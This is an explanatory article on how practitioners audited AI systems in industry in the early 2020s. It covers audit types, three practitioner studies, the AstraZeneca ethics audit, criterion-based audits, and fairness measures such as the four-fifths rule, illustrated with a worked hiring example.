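# How practitioners audited AI systems in industry in the early 2020s: methods, tools and actual practice

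## What was an AI audit, who carried it out, and how do we know?

An AI audit is an evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria, with findings that go to the company, the public or a regulator. "Algorithmic audit" usually means the same thing. These audits became a recognisable line of work between about 2020 and 2023, when auditors examined software that screens job applicants, insurance and credit models, facial recognition, and the ranking systems of social media platforms. Large technology companies set up audit teams among their own engineers. Consultancies began to sell audits to companies that had no such team. Journalists, academics and campaign groups tested systems without an invitation from their owners.

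Reports of harm drove much of the auditing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), the first broad survey of the field, cites automated systems that wrongly refused people of colour welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages, and wrongful arrests that resulted from biased facial recognition. Auditing had grown faster than agreement on how to do it. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, said in an interview for the paper that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point" and called the category mostly aspirational.

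Other researchers have since adopted the survey's definition, in which an auditor evaluates a system against specific criteria, then gives findings and recommendations to the auditee (the organisation whose system it is), to the public, or to another body such as a regulator or a court. This definition is broad, because nobody outside the auditee has to see the results and the criteria can come from anywhere. Financial auditors check accounts against published accounting rules, but an AI auditor in 2021 might check a system against discrimination law, the client's own ethics principles, or the auditor's own list. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, concluded in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that without commonly agreed standards an audit can offer advice but not assurance, meaning a conclusion on which outsiders may rely. By that test, much of what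 firms sold as AI auditing was consulting. Many of the auditors whom Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* doubted that they were doing "true" auditing.

Audits were also not clearly distinguished from related activities. Risk and impact assessments are used to anticipate how a system might affect people, and their questions are more open-ended than an audit's. In financial auditing, risk assessment is only one step in planning the audit. Interviewees in the Schiff study, however, used "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, so their accounts of "auditing" probably include some work that an accountant would call preparation. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit more narrowly as the independent evaluation of a deployed system, which, read strictly, excludes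 any check before launch.

Definitions of an audit have since become stricter. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. He takes this definition from *Auditing AI* (2026), a book by current and former affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and adds that "evaluation" or "assurance" might be the better word when a product team checks its own product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, require a qualified examiner and a systematic, evidence-based process whose purpose is assurance. Some engagements that counted as audits in 2021 would not meet these definitions.

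### First, second and third parties

Auditors commonly classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. Most first-party findings stay inside the company. In a rare public example, the press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

In a second-party audit, the auditee hires a contractor to do the audit. For example, the candidate-screening company HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which assessed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls this trade "audits-as-a-service" and counts the Big Four accounting firms among the sellers.

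Third-party auditors have no contract with the auditee. The standard example is the newsroom ProPublica, which in 2016 analysed a score that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. It found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants.

The three labels matter because auditors with more independence tend to have less access. An employee can usually see the code and the data but answers to the company that built them. A journalist is independent of the company but often sees only the system's outputs. A contractor falls somewhere between the two, since the client pays the fee and the contract determines what the contractor can see.

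Much of the literature divides audits into "internal" and "external" instead of using the three parties, but hired contractors count as external in some studies and internal in others. Schiff and colleagues use "external" mainly for hired contractors, while Ojewale and colleagues reserve it for investigations by journalists, lawyers, regulators, civil society groups and other third parties. A reader could therefore misunderstand a statement such as "external auditors struggle to get data", which would refer mainly to paid consultants in the first study and to uninvited investigators, such as journalists, in the second.

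The meaning of "third party" was also unsettled. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to conduct an audit. Its example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. In the 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji also co-wrote, that would be a second-party audit. *Outsider Oversight* also treats any contractual tie as "internal" oversight, so by its definitions the Myanmar assessment is both third-party and internal. The paper acknowledges the confusion and advises readers to look at who chose the auditor, who paid and who controlled the report.

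| Who does the audit | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Schiff and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues | Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee's own staff | First-party | Internal | Internal | First-party, internal |
| A contractor whom the auditee hires | Second-party | External | No separate category | Sometimes third-party, but internal |
| A journalist, academic or campaign group with no contract | Third-party | Outside the sample | External | External, but by convention not an audit |

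The label "third-party" matters because it is a selling point. When the hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had paid for and its own employees had co-written, researchers objected in an open letter.

Later writing has not settled the matter. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) classes recognised audit firms, notified bodies (the EU's term for product-testing organisations), researchers and civil society groups all as "external". Brundage and colleagues propose that third parties audit the leading AI developers, with deep access to non-public information. Developers who grant such access today generally do so through individually negotiated contracts, so a "third party" in 2026 may well have the kind of contract that would have made it a second party in 2021. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI systems joined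 to other systems and found that only 44.8% of the documents named an auditor. The documents often left implicit who led the audit and who was responsible for its result.

### Auditing an organisation or auditing a model

Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit examines how an organisation builds and oversees its AI systems, while a model-level audit examines one system's data, performance and outcomes. If a company used software to rank job applicants, a governance auditor would ask who approved the ranking model, what records exist of its testing, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. A model-level auditor would use the model's decisions to calculate, for example, the shares of female and male applicants it recommended for interview. A company may pass either audit and fail the other, since it may keep careful records of a model that discriminates, or use a model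 with even-handed results but have nobody who would notice if that changed.

Schiff and colleagues found both kinds in the market. Of the 23 organisations in their study, ten offered or ran governance audits, five ran model-level audits and four did both. The other four sold software subscriptions for testing things like bias or privacy. Schiff and colleagues call the model-level audits "algorithmic audits", a narrower use of the term than usual.

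The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, split the model-level work further into empirical audits, which measure what a system does from its inputs and outputs, and technical audits, which look at the code, the training data and the method. The Wall Street Journal carried out an empirical audit in 2021 when it set 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and observed what the app recommended to them. Such an audit can reveal that something is wrong without revealing why. To find the cause, the auditor needs access to the system's internals, for example to check what quantity the developers trained the model to optimise. One of the Forum's examples of a governance audit involves a trustee whom Google offered to appoint, after an investigation by the UK competition authority, to check the company's internal processes for changing its Chrome browser.

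Proposals for auditing the largest developers have since shifted their focus towards the organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and judges the whole company by the result. They are concerned about risks that testing a released model cannot reveal, such as weak information security or a dangerous system used only inside the company.

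### Three studies of practitioners

Most of what we know about ordinary AI auditing in the early 2020s comes from asking auditors about their work. Companies kept most audit reports private, and the published ones are too few to represent the rest. Three studies provide most of this evidence.

The earliest is the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. They first listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some involvement in AI auditing, then held ten interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. They interviewed four first-party auditors, four second-party auditors, a journalist who audits systems as a third party, and Whittaker, a researcher. The interviews shaped an anonymous online questionnaire, open from 23 September to 29 October 2021, which drew 152 responses. Only 56 of the respondents had worked on an audit. Of these, 12 identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as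 third-party, so at least 17 placed themselves in none of the three groups.

Between April and August 2022, Schiff and colleagues approached 100 people and interviewed 34 of them, in 26 individual and three group conversations of about 45 minutes each. The interviewees came from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited others, and 13 were start-ups. The other five, in finance, telecommunications, retail and insurance, had staff who audited in-house. All the interviewees worked in the private sector, so the study contains almost nothing about journalists, regulators or campaign groups.

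Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including newsrooms, universities, government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies. They studied audit tools, which they define as any software, framework, checklist or service that helps with an audit, and catalogued 390 of them between August 2022 and September 2023.

The studies fill gaps in one another. The survey reached every kind of auditor but only a few of each. Schiff and colleagues give the fullest account of hired contractors, and Ojewale and colleagues give the fullest account of outsiders. If a contractor in one study and a journalist in another describe the same obstacle, auditors in general probably face it.

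That inference is limited because the studies are not fully independent. Raji is an author of the first and the third. The field was also small enough for researchers and subjects to know each other. Asked in the survey to name "best in class" auditors, six respondents named Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Raji, two of whom had written the questionnaire. Ojewale and colleagues began recruiting in their own professional networks and then followed referrals. Some people may have taken part in more than one study, but readers cannot check because many participants stayed anonymous.

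### How much weight the numbers bear

All three studies rely mainly on what auditors said about their own work. The researchers did not watch audits, and they could seldom check an answer against a document. In the survey, 65% of the auditors reported testing results for combined categories, such as Black women, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues could not assess the claim because so few respondents shared an example. Auditors' accounts of their own work are probably too favorable. Consultants who sell audits have reason to describe their audits as thorough and to predict that new laws will make everybody need one. Unflattering admissions, such as that clients ignored the recommendations, deserve more trust because auditors gain little by making them.

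The samples also consist of volunteers. Of the 152 survey responses, 57 came from the researchers' list, about 13% of the people on it. The other 95 came through a public link shared on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group whose readers presumably care more about algorithmic harm than the average corporate data scientist. Nobody knows how many AI auditors there were in 2021, so we can't tell how closely the 56 auditors resemble the rest.

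The three studies provide evidence mainly about auditing in North America, with some about Europe and hardly any about anywhere else. Of the 56 auditors in the survey, 34 were in the United States, and Africa, Asia and South America had one each. Schiff and colleagues hold posts in the United States, Spain and Canada, and 18 of the 23 organisations in their study worked mainly in those countries. They acknowledge that their home countries and languages shaped the sample. Ojewale and colleagues held 22 of their interviews with practitioners in North America and five with practitioners in Europe. They also tried translated searches for tools, including on the Chinese search engine Baidu, but found nothing new, which they attributed to the limits of their search.

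The interview studies can establish that a practice existed and explain how it worked, but they are poor at showing how common it was. Schiff and colleagues report some counts (for example, 104 of 324 quotations about motives mention regulation), but they count quotations, not interviewees, and one person can supply many. Only the survey reports shares of auditors.

On many of the survey questions, only 43 or 46 of the 56 auditors answered, so one person more or less moves a percentage by about two points. It can also be unclear whom a percentage describes. In their discussion, Costanza-Chock and colleagues write that 95% of "AI auditors" agreed that audits should be mandatory, but in their results they give the same figure for all 152 respondents, 96 of whom had never worked on an audit.

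One often-repeated figure shows what small numbers do. According to the survey, 7% of auditors follow a standardised framework and set of tools. The paper gives no denominator for it. Suppose that 46 auditors answered, as they did for some other questions; this is an assumption. Then 7% means three people. A confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have moved such a result, and for small shares statisticians often use Wilson's version. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of answers and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

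centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Three out of 46 gives *p* = 0.065 and an interval with a centre of 0.099 and a half-width of 0.076, or about 2% to 18%. (The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would start below zero, which is impossible for a share.) The assumed denominator matters little, since three of 43 gives roughly 2% to 19% and four of 56 gives 3% to 17%. The survey therefore supports the statement that few auditors worked to a standardised framework, but it doesn't establish whether the share was closer to one in fifty or one in six.

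Shares near 50% are even less precise. A result of 50% from 46 answers has an interval of about 14 points on either side, so a reported "majority" of 53% or 55% may not be one. These intervals account only for chance in a random sample, not for who chose to answer or whether the answers were true, so the real uncertainty is wider by an amount that nobody can calculate.

Percentages for each type of auditor need the most caution, since each rests on a dozen people or fewer. On one question, Costanza-Chock and colleagues report a figure of 38% for third-party auditors. The sample had at most 11 such auditors, so the figure must be three out of eight, with a confidence interval from 14% to 69%. Very large differences can still be detected in samples this small. No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party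 auditors, which must be seven out of twelve. If all 12 first-party auditors answered, their interval ends at 24%, while the interval for second-party auditors starts at 32%. The figure for third-party auditors was 50%, but the samples are too small to show whether second-party or third-party auditors lacked access more often.

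## What steps did an audit go through?

AI auditors in the early 2020s had no compulsory procedure, but they could start from a detailed proposal. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) described how a company's own staff could audit a product before its launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Because no general standard existed, the auditors would check the product against the company's own declared AI principles, such as privacy or non-discrimination. Several of the proposed methods came from industries with a long history of safety checks. One was failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace engineers use to list systematically how a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. Another was the design history file, which medical device makers must keep as a record of how they developed a product.

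The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Schiff and colleagues list a sixth, post-audit stage, and match each pair of stages to one of the three phases of a financial audit.

| Phase of a financial audit | Stage of an AI audit | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scoping | Establish the product's purpose and its possible harms | Product requirements, statement of principles, ethical review, social impact assessment |
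| Planning | Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | Stakeholder map, system overview, interview findings, first FMEA |
| Performing | Artifact collection | Gather the records of development | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Performing | Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, ethical risk chart |
| Reporting | Reflection | Compare the results with the principles | Final risk analysis, remediation plan, design history file, summary report |
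| Reporting | Post-audit | Review the remediation plan with the company's leaders before deployment | The same plan |

Schiff and colleagues conclude that this sequence is "highly representative" of how both in-house auditors and hired contractors worked. But the match is loose. Almost any investigation has to be planned, performed and reported, so following these phases is weak evidence of how thorough an audit was. Audits differed in what auditors did within each phase.

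### Planning

To show how the stages work, Raji and colleagues invent a consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements, look for similar products elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly use either system at this stage. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be a disappointed customer, while an error by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

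In the next stage, mapping, the auditors interview the engineers, partly to learn about choices that don't show up in the performance figures, such as whether the developers preferred false alarms to missed cases. They also begin the FMEA and find a problem even with the photo booth. It would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling has a different meaning, so the design itself would exclude them.

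Hired auditors often had to settle more basic matters first. Data scientists, executives or risk managers could request an audit, and they did not always want the same thing. One American auditor told Schiff and colleagues that success on a project had meant forcing the teams to talk to each other and translating the data scientists' ideas for the compliance staff. The client and the auditor negotiated what the audit would cover, often continuing during the work. A lead auditor typically managed the project and called in specialists in data science, law, ethics or data protection as the scope required.

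An audit took anywhere from a few weeks to a year or more. Schiff and colleagues don't give a typical length, but they say it depended mainly on whether the client's staff were available, whether the data and other evidence existed, and whether the auditors had to do extra fieldwork. Auditors may have spent months waiting for records, so a long audit was not necessarily a thorough one. Many contractors hoped the client would hire them again, often for consulting as well as auditing. That gave them a reason to accept a narrow scope if the client preferred one.

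### Performing

In the artifact collection stage, the auditors use a checklist to confirm that the product team has written all the required documents. The two most important are the model card, which describes a model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups of people, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created and what it contains. The photo booth's developers trained their model on CelebA, a public collection of face images. According to the datasheet, 77.8% of the people in it were 45 or younger, which is a reason to test the booth on older customers. If documents are missing, the auditors can require the product team to write them afterwards, or write them themselves.

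Auditors commonly found documents missing. Many of the clients Schiff's interviewees described lacked even a basic inventory of their models, and auditors spent much of their time urging them to create one.

In the Raji framework, auditors start testing from the failures that the FMEA predicted. For the screening tool, they feed in varied user profiles and look for signs that the model has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, mid or low, judging its likelihood by how often the failure occurred in the tests and its severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews.

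Schiff and colleagues found that two activities dominated this phase in practice. One was risk management, in which auditors put far more effort into identifying risks than into measuring them, and less still into reducing them. Auditors used scorecards and questionnaires for this work. One Spanish company required products to pass a pre-launch assessment that included 14 "very specific questions" related to each of the company's five principles. Raji and colleagues had warned that checklists can turn into box-ticking, and they advised auditors to ask engineers to describe their process instead of answering yes or no. They had also warned that an approach based only on risk can miss a technology's largest social effects, but the vast majority of the audits described in the interviews were risk-based.

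The other activity was model validation. An in-house auditor in Canada described reviewing a model's whole life cycle, asking whether the developer had chosen a suitable method, selected the right data and tested the result properly. More often, auditors looked only at the model's outputs, usually testing for differences between groups. Even that depended on whether the client was willing and able to share the model and its data.

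Some auditors went on to fix the systems they had tested. One American auditor enjoyed telling clients that removing 20 features (input variables) and changing some settings had given a model "far less disparate impact", meaning that its results differed less between groups. Several auditors built new models for their clients, who then chose how much accuracy to trade for fairness. These changes may well have helped the people whom the models assessed, but an auditor who returned the following year would have been checking their own work.

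Clients also increasingly wanted to monitor their models after deployment, so auditors helped set up dashboards that flagged a model for review when its accuracy fell, the gap between groups widened, or the incoming data no longer resembled the training data. Interviewees found no obvious answer to how large a change should trigger a review. Repeat audits were also difficult. One auditor found that several systems had gone out of use before she could examine them again, and that the previous year's metrics no longer suited the systems still in use.

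### Reporting, and why the documents varied

At the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a remediation plan. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off until a customer opts in. The child abuse project might stop altogether. All the records go into the design history file, and the auditors write a summary report from it.

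Raji and colleagues don't specify how small the gap in a model's error rates between groups must be before engineers can launch it. Safety engineers usually work to a defined limit of tolerable risk. Raji and colleagues suggest that people could develop similar limits for ethical risks, but they don't propose any. Two auditors could therefore follow the same steps, get the same numbers and disagree about whether the model is ready to launch.

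Almost every audit that Schiff and colleagues heard about ended in a technical report, nearly always for the client alone. Contractors typically designed their own templates. Data scientists received model validation reports, some built into Jupyter notebooks (files that combine program code with its results), while managers received recommendations about governance. Auditors did not consistently produce the documents that Raji and colleagues had prescribed, such as the social impact assessment.

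Audits varied even though auditors knew the frameworks. They often began with a standard one, then adapted it to the system, the client and the purpose of the engagement. A bias test of one hiring model produces different documents from a review of how an insurer approves all its models. Clients also had different records to offer, and asked for different things depending on which regulation concerned them. The Raji framework permits much of this variation. Auditors may apply it in full or in a lighter version, choose the format of the risk analysis, and expect the tests to differ widely from case to case. The criteria come from each company's own principles, so auditors who used the framework followed the same order of work without a shared standard for passing, and readers could not safely compare their reports.

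### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, observed an audit as it took place, and such studies are rarer than auditors' own accounts. Over 12 months they joined meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, which had more than 76,000 employees. The study was not fully independent, because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, but it reports a good deal that a company would not choose to advertise.

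AstraZeneca published five ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020. In the last quarter of 2021 it hired a professional services firm, which the study does not name, to find out how far the company had adopted them. Because AstraZeneca hired the firm, this was a second-party audit, although Mökander and Floridi call the firm an independent third party. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then examined selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents. They did not inspect source code or datasets, or test any model. "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" said one employee, who was puzzled that the auditors asked only about assumptions and paperwork.

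Even this "relatively light-touch" audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, the equivalent of three or four people working full-time. That figure excludes the work of about four full-time staff who wrote the principles and spread them through the company during 2020 and 2021. Staff in some parts of AstraZeneca still did not know about the internal compliance document when the audit began.

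The auditors' main difficulties were organisational. One was deciding what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risky systems, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that his team did only large-scale statistics, not AI. AstraZeneca listed examples instead of setting a strict definition. Its rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test used in ordinary data analysis.

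The examples helped employees classify their own projects, but the company still had no inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to identify and select projects for detailed review. This was a serious weakness because nobody could tell whether the selected projects resembled the rest, and a department with something to hide could have put forward its best work. Mökander and Floridi don't suggest that any department did so.

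Another difficulty was that AstraZeneca was decentralised, so a rule that high-risk systems need closer supervision could mean different things in different parts of the company. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, usually understood "risk" as harm to patients, while commercial staff understood it in financial or contractual terms.

Systems bought from outside suppliers were even harder to audit. AstraZeneca's principles called for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how developers had collected and cleaned their data. Neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully answer this for bought-in systems. One employee had asked a partner for the training data and failed to get it. Mökander and Floridi point out that if a company applies its rules only to systems built in-house, teams may send their most sensitive projects to outside partners. *Challenges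 and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), a later paper written with AstraZeneca staff, advises companies to manage risk in procurement as well as in development.

Much of the audit's benefit came before the auditors arrived. Managers who knew about the audit in advance talked to their teams about the principles and set up procedures to show compliance. Some employees worried that preparing for the audit had become an end in itself. Mökander and Floridi state that an audit of this kind can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not claims about the effects that a self-learning system will have over time.

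### Auditing against fixed criteria

AstraZeneca's auditors relied on open-ended questions. One of them said that the rich information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions" and not from a prepared list. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly opposite approach, the criterion audit, in which the auditor works from a public list of conditions and decides whether the evidence satisfies each one. Lam and the others all work for BABL AI, an American audit firm that had used the procedure since 2022 for audits under New York City's law on hiring software.

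The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The client submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by inspecting message logs or watching the client repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion, along with an overall opinion. The client may see it beforehand to correct factual errors.
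5. The system receives a certificate that shows the outcome.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under the New York law. Eight concern the comparison of the tool's results across groups, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. Each criterion has more detailed conditions. For instance, the client must justify what it counts as a favourable result, and the auditor judges whether interview invitations or job offers would be the better measure. Whoever is responsible for addressing bias must also have enough influence to get the product changed. The law requires only the comparison, but Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because they doubted that anyone could rely on it without knowing who had supervised it and which risks they had considered.

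In this procedure the client runs the tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification and argue that auditors who do the testing themselves may be too close to it to judge it. They acknowledge that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. In a case study on the UK government's website, BABL AI says the method takes less time and money than having auditors do the assessments, and reduces the auditors' liability. These advantages benefit the firm and its clients but do not make the findings more reliable.

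The best-known attempt to write audit criteria for the whole field comes from ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that modelled its scheme on financial auditing. It drafts criteria with volunteers and other contributors, trains and certifies auditors, including BABL AI's, and licenses its rules to audit firms. It had more than 1,500 contributors according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023), and more than 3,200 according to its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). Every criterion must be binary, meaning that a system either complies or does not. According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an auditor faced with an ambiguous criterion will presume, to be safe, that the system fails. ForHumanity's ideal is for common practice or a government to settle the criteria, and for independent bodies then to certify compliance.

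Binary answers make audits easier to compare, but auditors still have to use judgement. One of BABL AI's criteria is that the client's risk assessment must show "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and two competent auditors could disagree about what is appropriate. Lam and colleagues accept that auditors need to make such judgements and report that most auditors learn how on the job. They also warn of opinion shopping, in which clients look for the auditor most likely to pass them. An auditor who sets demanding criteria may lose business to one who doesn't. As of 2024, no set of criteria was accepted widely enough in the industry to prevent this.

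Open questions and fixed criteria suit different purposes. CDT (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation, places inquiries into AI systems on a scale from exploratory to specific, and notes that broad exploration can uncover problems nobody had foreseen. A criterion audit is near the specific end. It will rarely find a harm that nobody considered when writing the criteria, but it gives outsiders a result they can check against a published list. Mökander and Floridi suggest that a large company needs both uniform procedures for checking compliance with the law and locally adapted ones for exploring risk.

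Standards bodies have since begun to set requirements for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. BSI, the British standards body, which sells such certification, calls it the first international standard of its kind. The standard applies to audits of how a company manages AI, so it does not specify which tests an auditor should run on a particular model.

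### Auditing a whole system

A model is only one part of the product that people encounter. Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that displays candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. Two groups could have almost the same average score but differ sharply in how many of their members reach that page, so an auditor who looked only at the scores would miss the problem.

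The 2026 review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 that treated how parts are joined into a system as central to the audit. It distinguishes three places where these joins can fail. In a hospital, for example, patient records may reach a diagnostic model in the wrong format. Doctors may misuse the system's recommendations when deciding whom to treat first. A general-purpose language model may also summarise a patient's records badly, and a separate model may then use the faulty summary to predict the patient's risk.

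In the review, 65.5% of the documents proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. The documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 different qualities to assess, but fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Technical performance was the most common quality, in 69% of the documents. Only six documents (10.3%) assessed whether connected parts were compatible. Many also treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. For example, one study of software for detecting skin cancer was presented as an audit of AI systems but reported only measurements of the models.

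These figures describe the literature better than they describe industry practice. The authors searched mainly academic databases in November 2024 and acknowledge that this probably under-represents work by companies and community groups. Private audits of whole systems may be more common than the review suggests, or just less well documented.

The gap matters more now that companies build many products on general-purpose models from a few suppliers. Only 29.3% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. In those documents, auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace faults between the model and the application. Only about a quarter of all the documents discussed direct involvement by outside vendors. In 2021, AstraZeneca and its auditors had been unable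 to see the training data of vendors of this kind.

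## What did auditors measure, and how?

Auditors in the early 2020s measured models and data more often than they examined the organisations that built them. In the survey behind *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 77% of auditors said they assessed a system's accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and the same share said they assessed the quality of its training data. (The paper's chart shows 78% for both, which would be 36 of the 46 auditors who answered.) Fewer said they assessed real-world outcomes (74%), compliance with the law (65%), or security, privacy and consent (59%). Only 51% looked at the corporate environment and engineering process, and 51% checked whether people had a working way to report harm. The difference between 77% and 74% is only one or two people, but the difference between 77% and 51% is unlikely to be due to chance.

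More than 70% of the auditors used each of the four most common methods: checking that the training data suited the model, assessing whether the data was representative, looking for bias in the input data, and measuring accuracy for separate subgroups. Fewer than 40% used each of the four least common methods: testing whether the system could withstand adversarial use, training the client's employees to recognise bias and harm, examining the team's diversity, and assessing protection for whistleblowers. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the less common methods as structural or qualitative. That description fits three of them, but resistance to adversarial use is a technical property, so a preference for quantitative methods can't fully explain why these four were used less.

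The audits that Schiff and colleagues heard about in interviews also concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability and neglected other ethical principles. The researchers attribute this to regulators' emphasis on technical risk.

Auditors disagreed about whether measuring outcomes was enough. The survey asked whether respondents agreed that bias audits should focus on disparate outcomes and that the code and methodology are not important. Overall, 74% disagreed, but only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors did. The samples are tiny, but the third-party figure is consistent with those auditors' limited access, while the first-party figure is more surprising.

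### One hiring tool, several measurements

Most of the measurements are simple arithmetic, as an invented example can show. Suppose that 200 men and 150 women apply for a job and a screening tool decides who gets an interview. Suppose also that somebody knows which applicants are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the tool passes them (true positives, TP) | 70 | 42 |
| Qualified, but the tool rejects them (false negatives, FN) | 30 | 18 |
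| Unqualified, but the tool passes them (false positives, FP) | 10 | 3 |
| Unqualified, and the tool rejects them (true negatives, TN) | 90 | 87 |
| All applicants (*n*) | 200 | 150 |

An auditor might begin with the data on which the developers trained the tool. One simple test of representativeness is

representation ratio = group's share of the training data / group's share of the people the system will assess

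Women are 43% of the applicants. If they made up only 20% of the training records, the ratio of the two shares would be 0.20/0.43 = 0.47, so women would appear about half as often as they should. Even with a ratio of 1, the data could be unsound, because the records could still reflect years of unfair decisions about women.

The auditor could then calculate the tool's performance separately for men and women, a procedure that researchers call disaggregated evaluation.

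| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / *n* | 80% | 86% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / *n* | 40% | 30% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 3.3% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 87.5% | 93.3% |

The tool's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, is higher for women. Its selection rate is higher for men. The true positive rate, the share of qualified people it passes, is the same for both. The false positive rate, the share of unqualified people it passes, is three times as high for men as for women. Positive predictive value, the share of people it passes who are qualified, is higher for women.

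### The four-fifths rule

To compare selection rates, auditors often used the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

For the women in the example, the ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The usual threshold is 0.80, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), adopted with other federal agencies. Under this "four-fifths rule", the agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool therefore fails, and would have needed to pass 48 women instead of 45 to reach the threshold.

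A tool that fails the rule may still be legal. An employer can defend it with a validation study, such as one showing that the scores predict job performance, and should look for an equally valid method with less adverse impact. The agencies also normally start with the whole hiring process. If interviewers later chose enough women to balance the final result, the agencies would not usually examine the screening tool, so an auditor who tested only the tool could report a problem that they would not pursue.

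The guidelines cover discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group, but expressly exclude the laws on age and disability discrimination. Yet age, sex, and race or ethnicity were the only three categories that more than half of the surveyed auditors considered. An auditor who applied the 0.80 threshold to older applicants was using a standard from another area of law.

EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing rules on adverse impact apply to hiring software, and New York City made the impact ratio part of a compulsory audit. The EEOC now intends to rescind the guidelines and has listed them on its regulatory agenda, although the National Law Review points out that the agenda only states intent and changes no law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. Burrows (2026),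 a former EEOC chair, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act itself protects against disparate impact. Withdrawing the guidelines would remove the agencies' familiar threshold but not that protection.

### Could the gap be chance?

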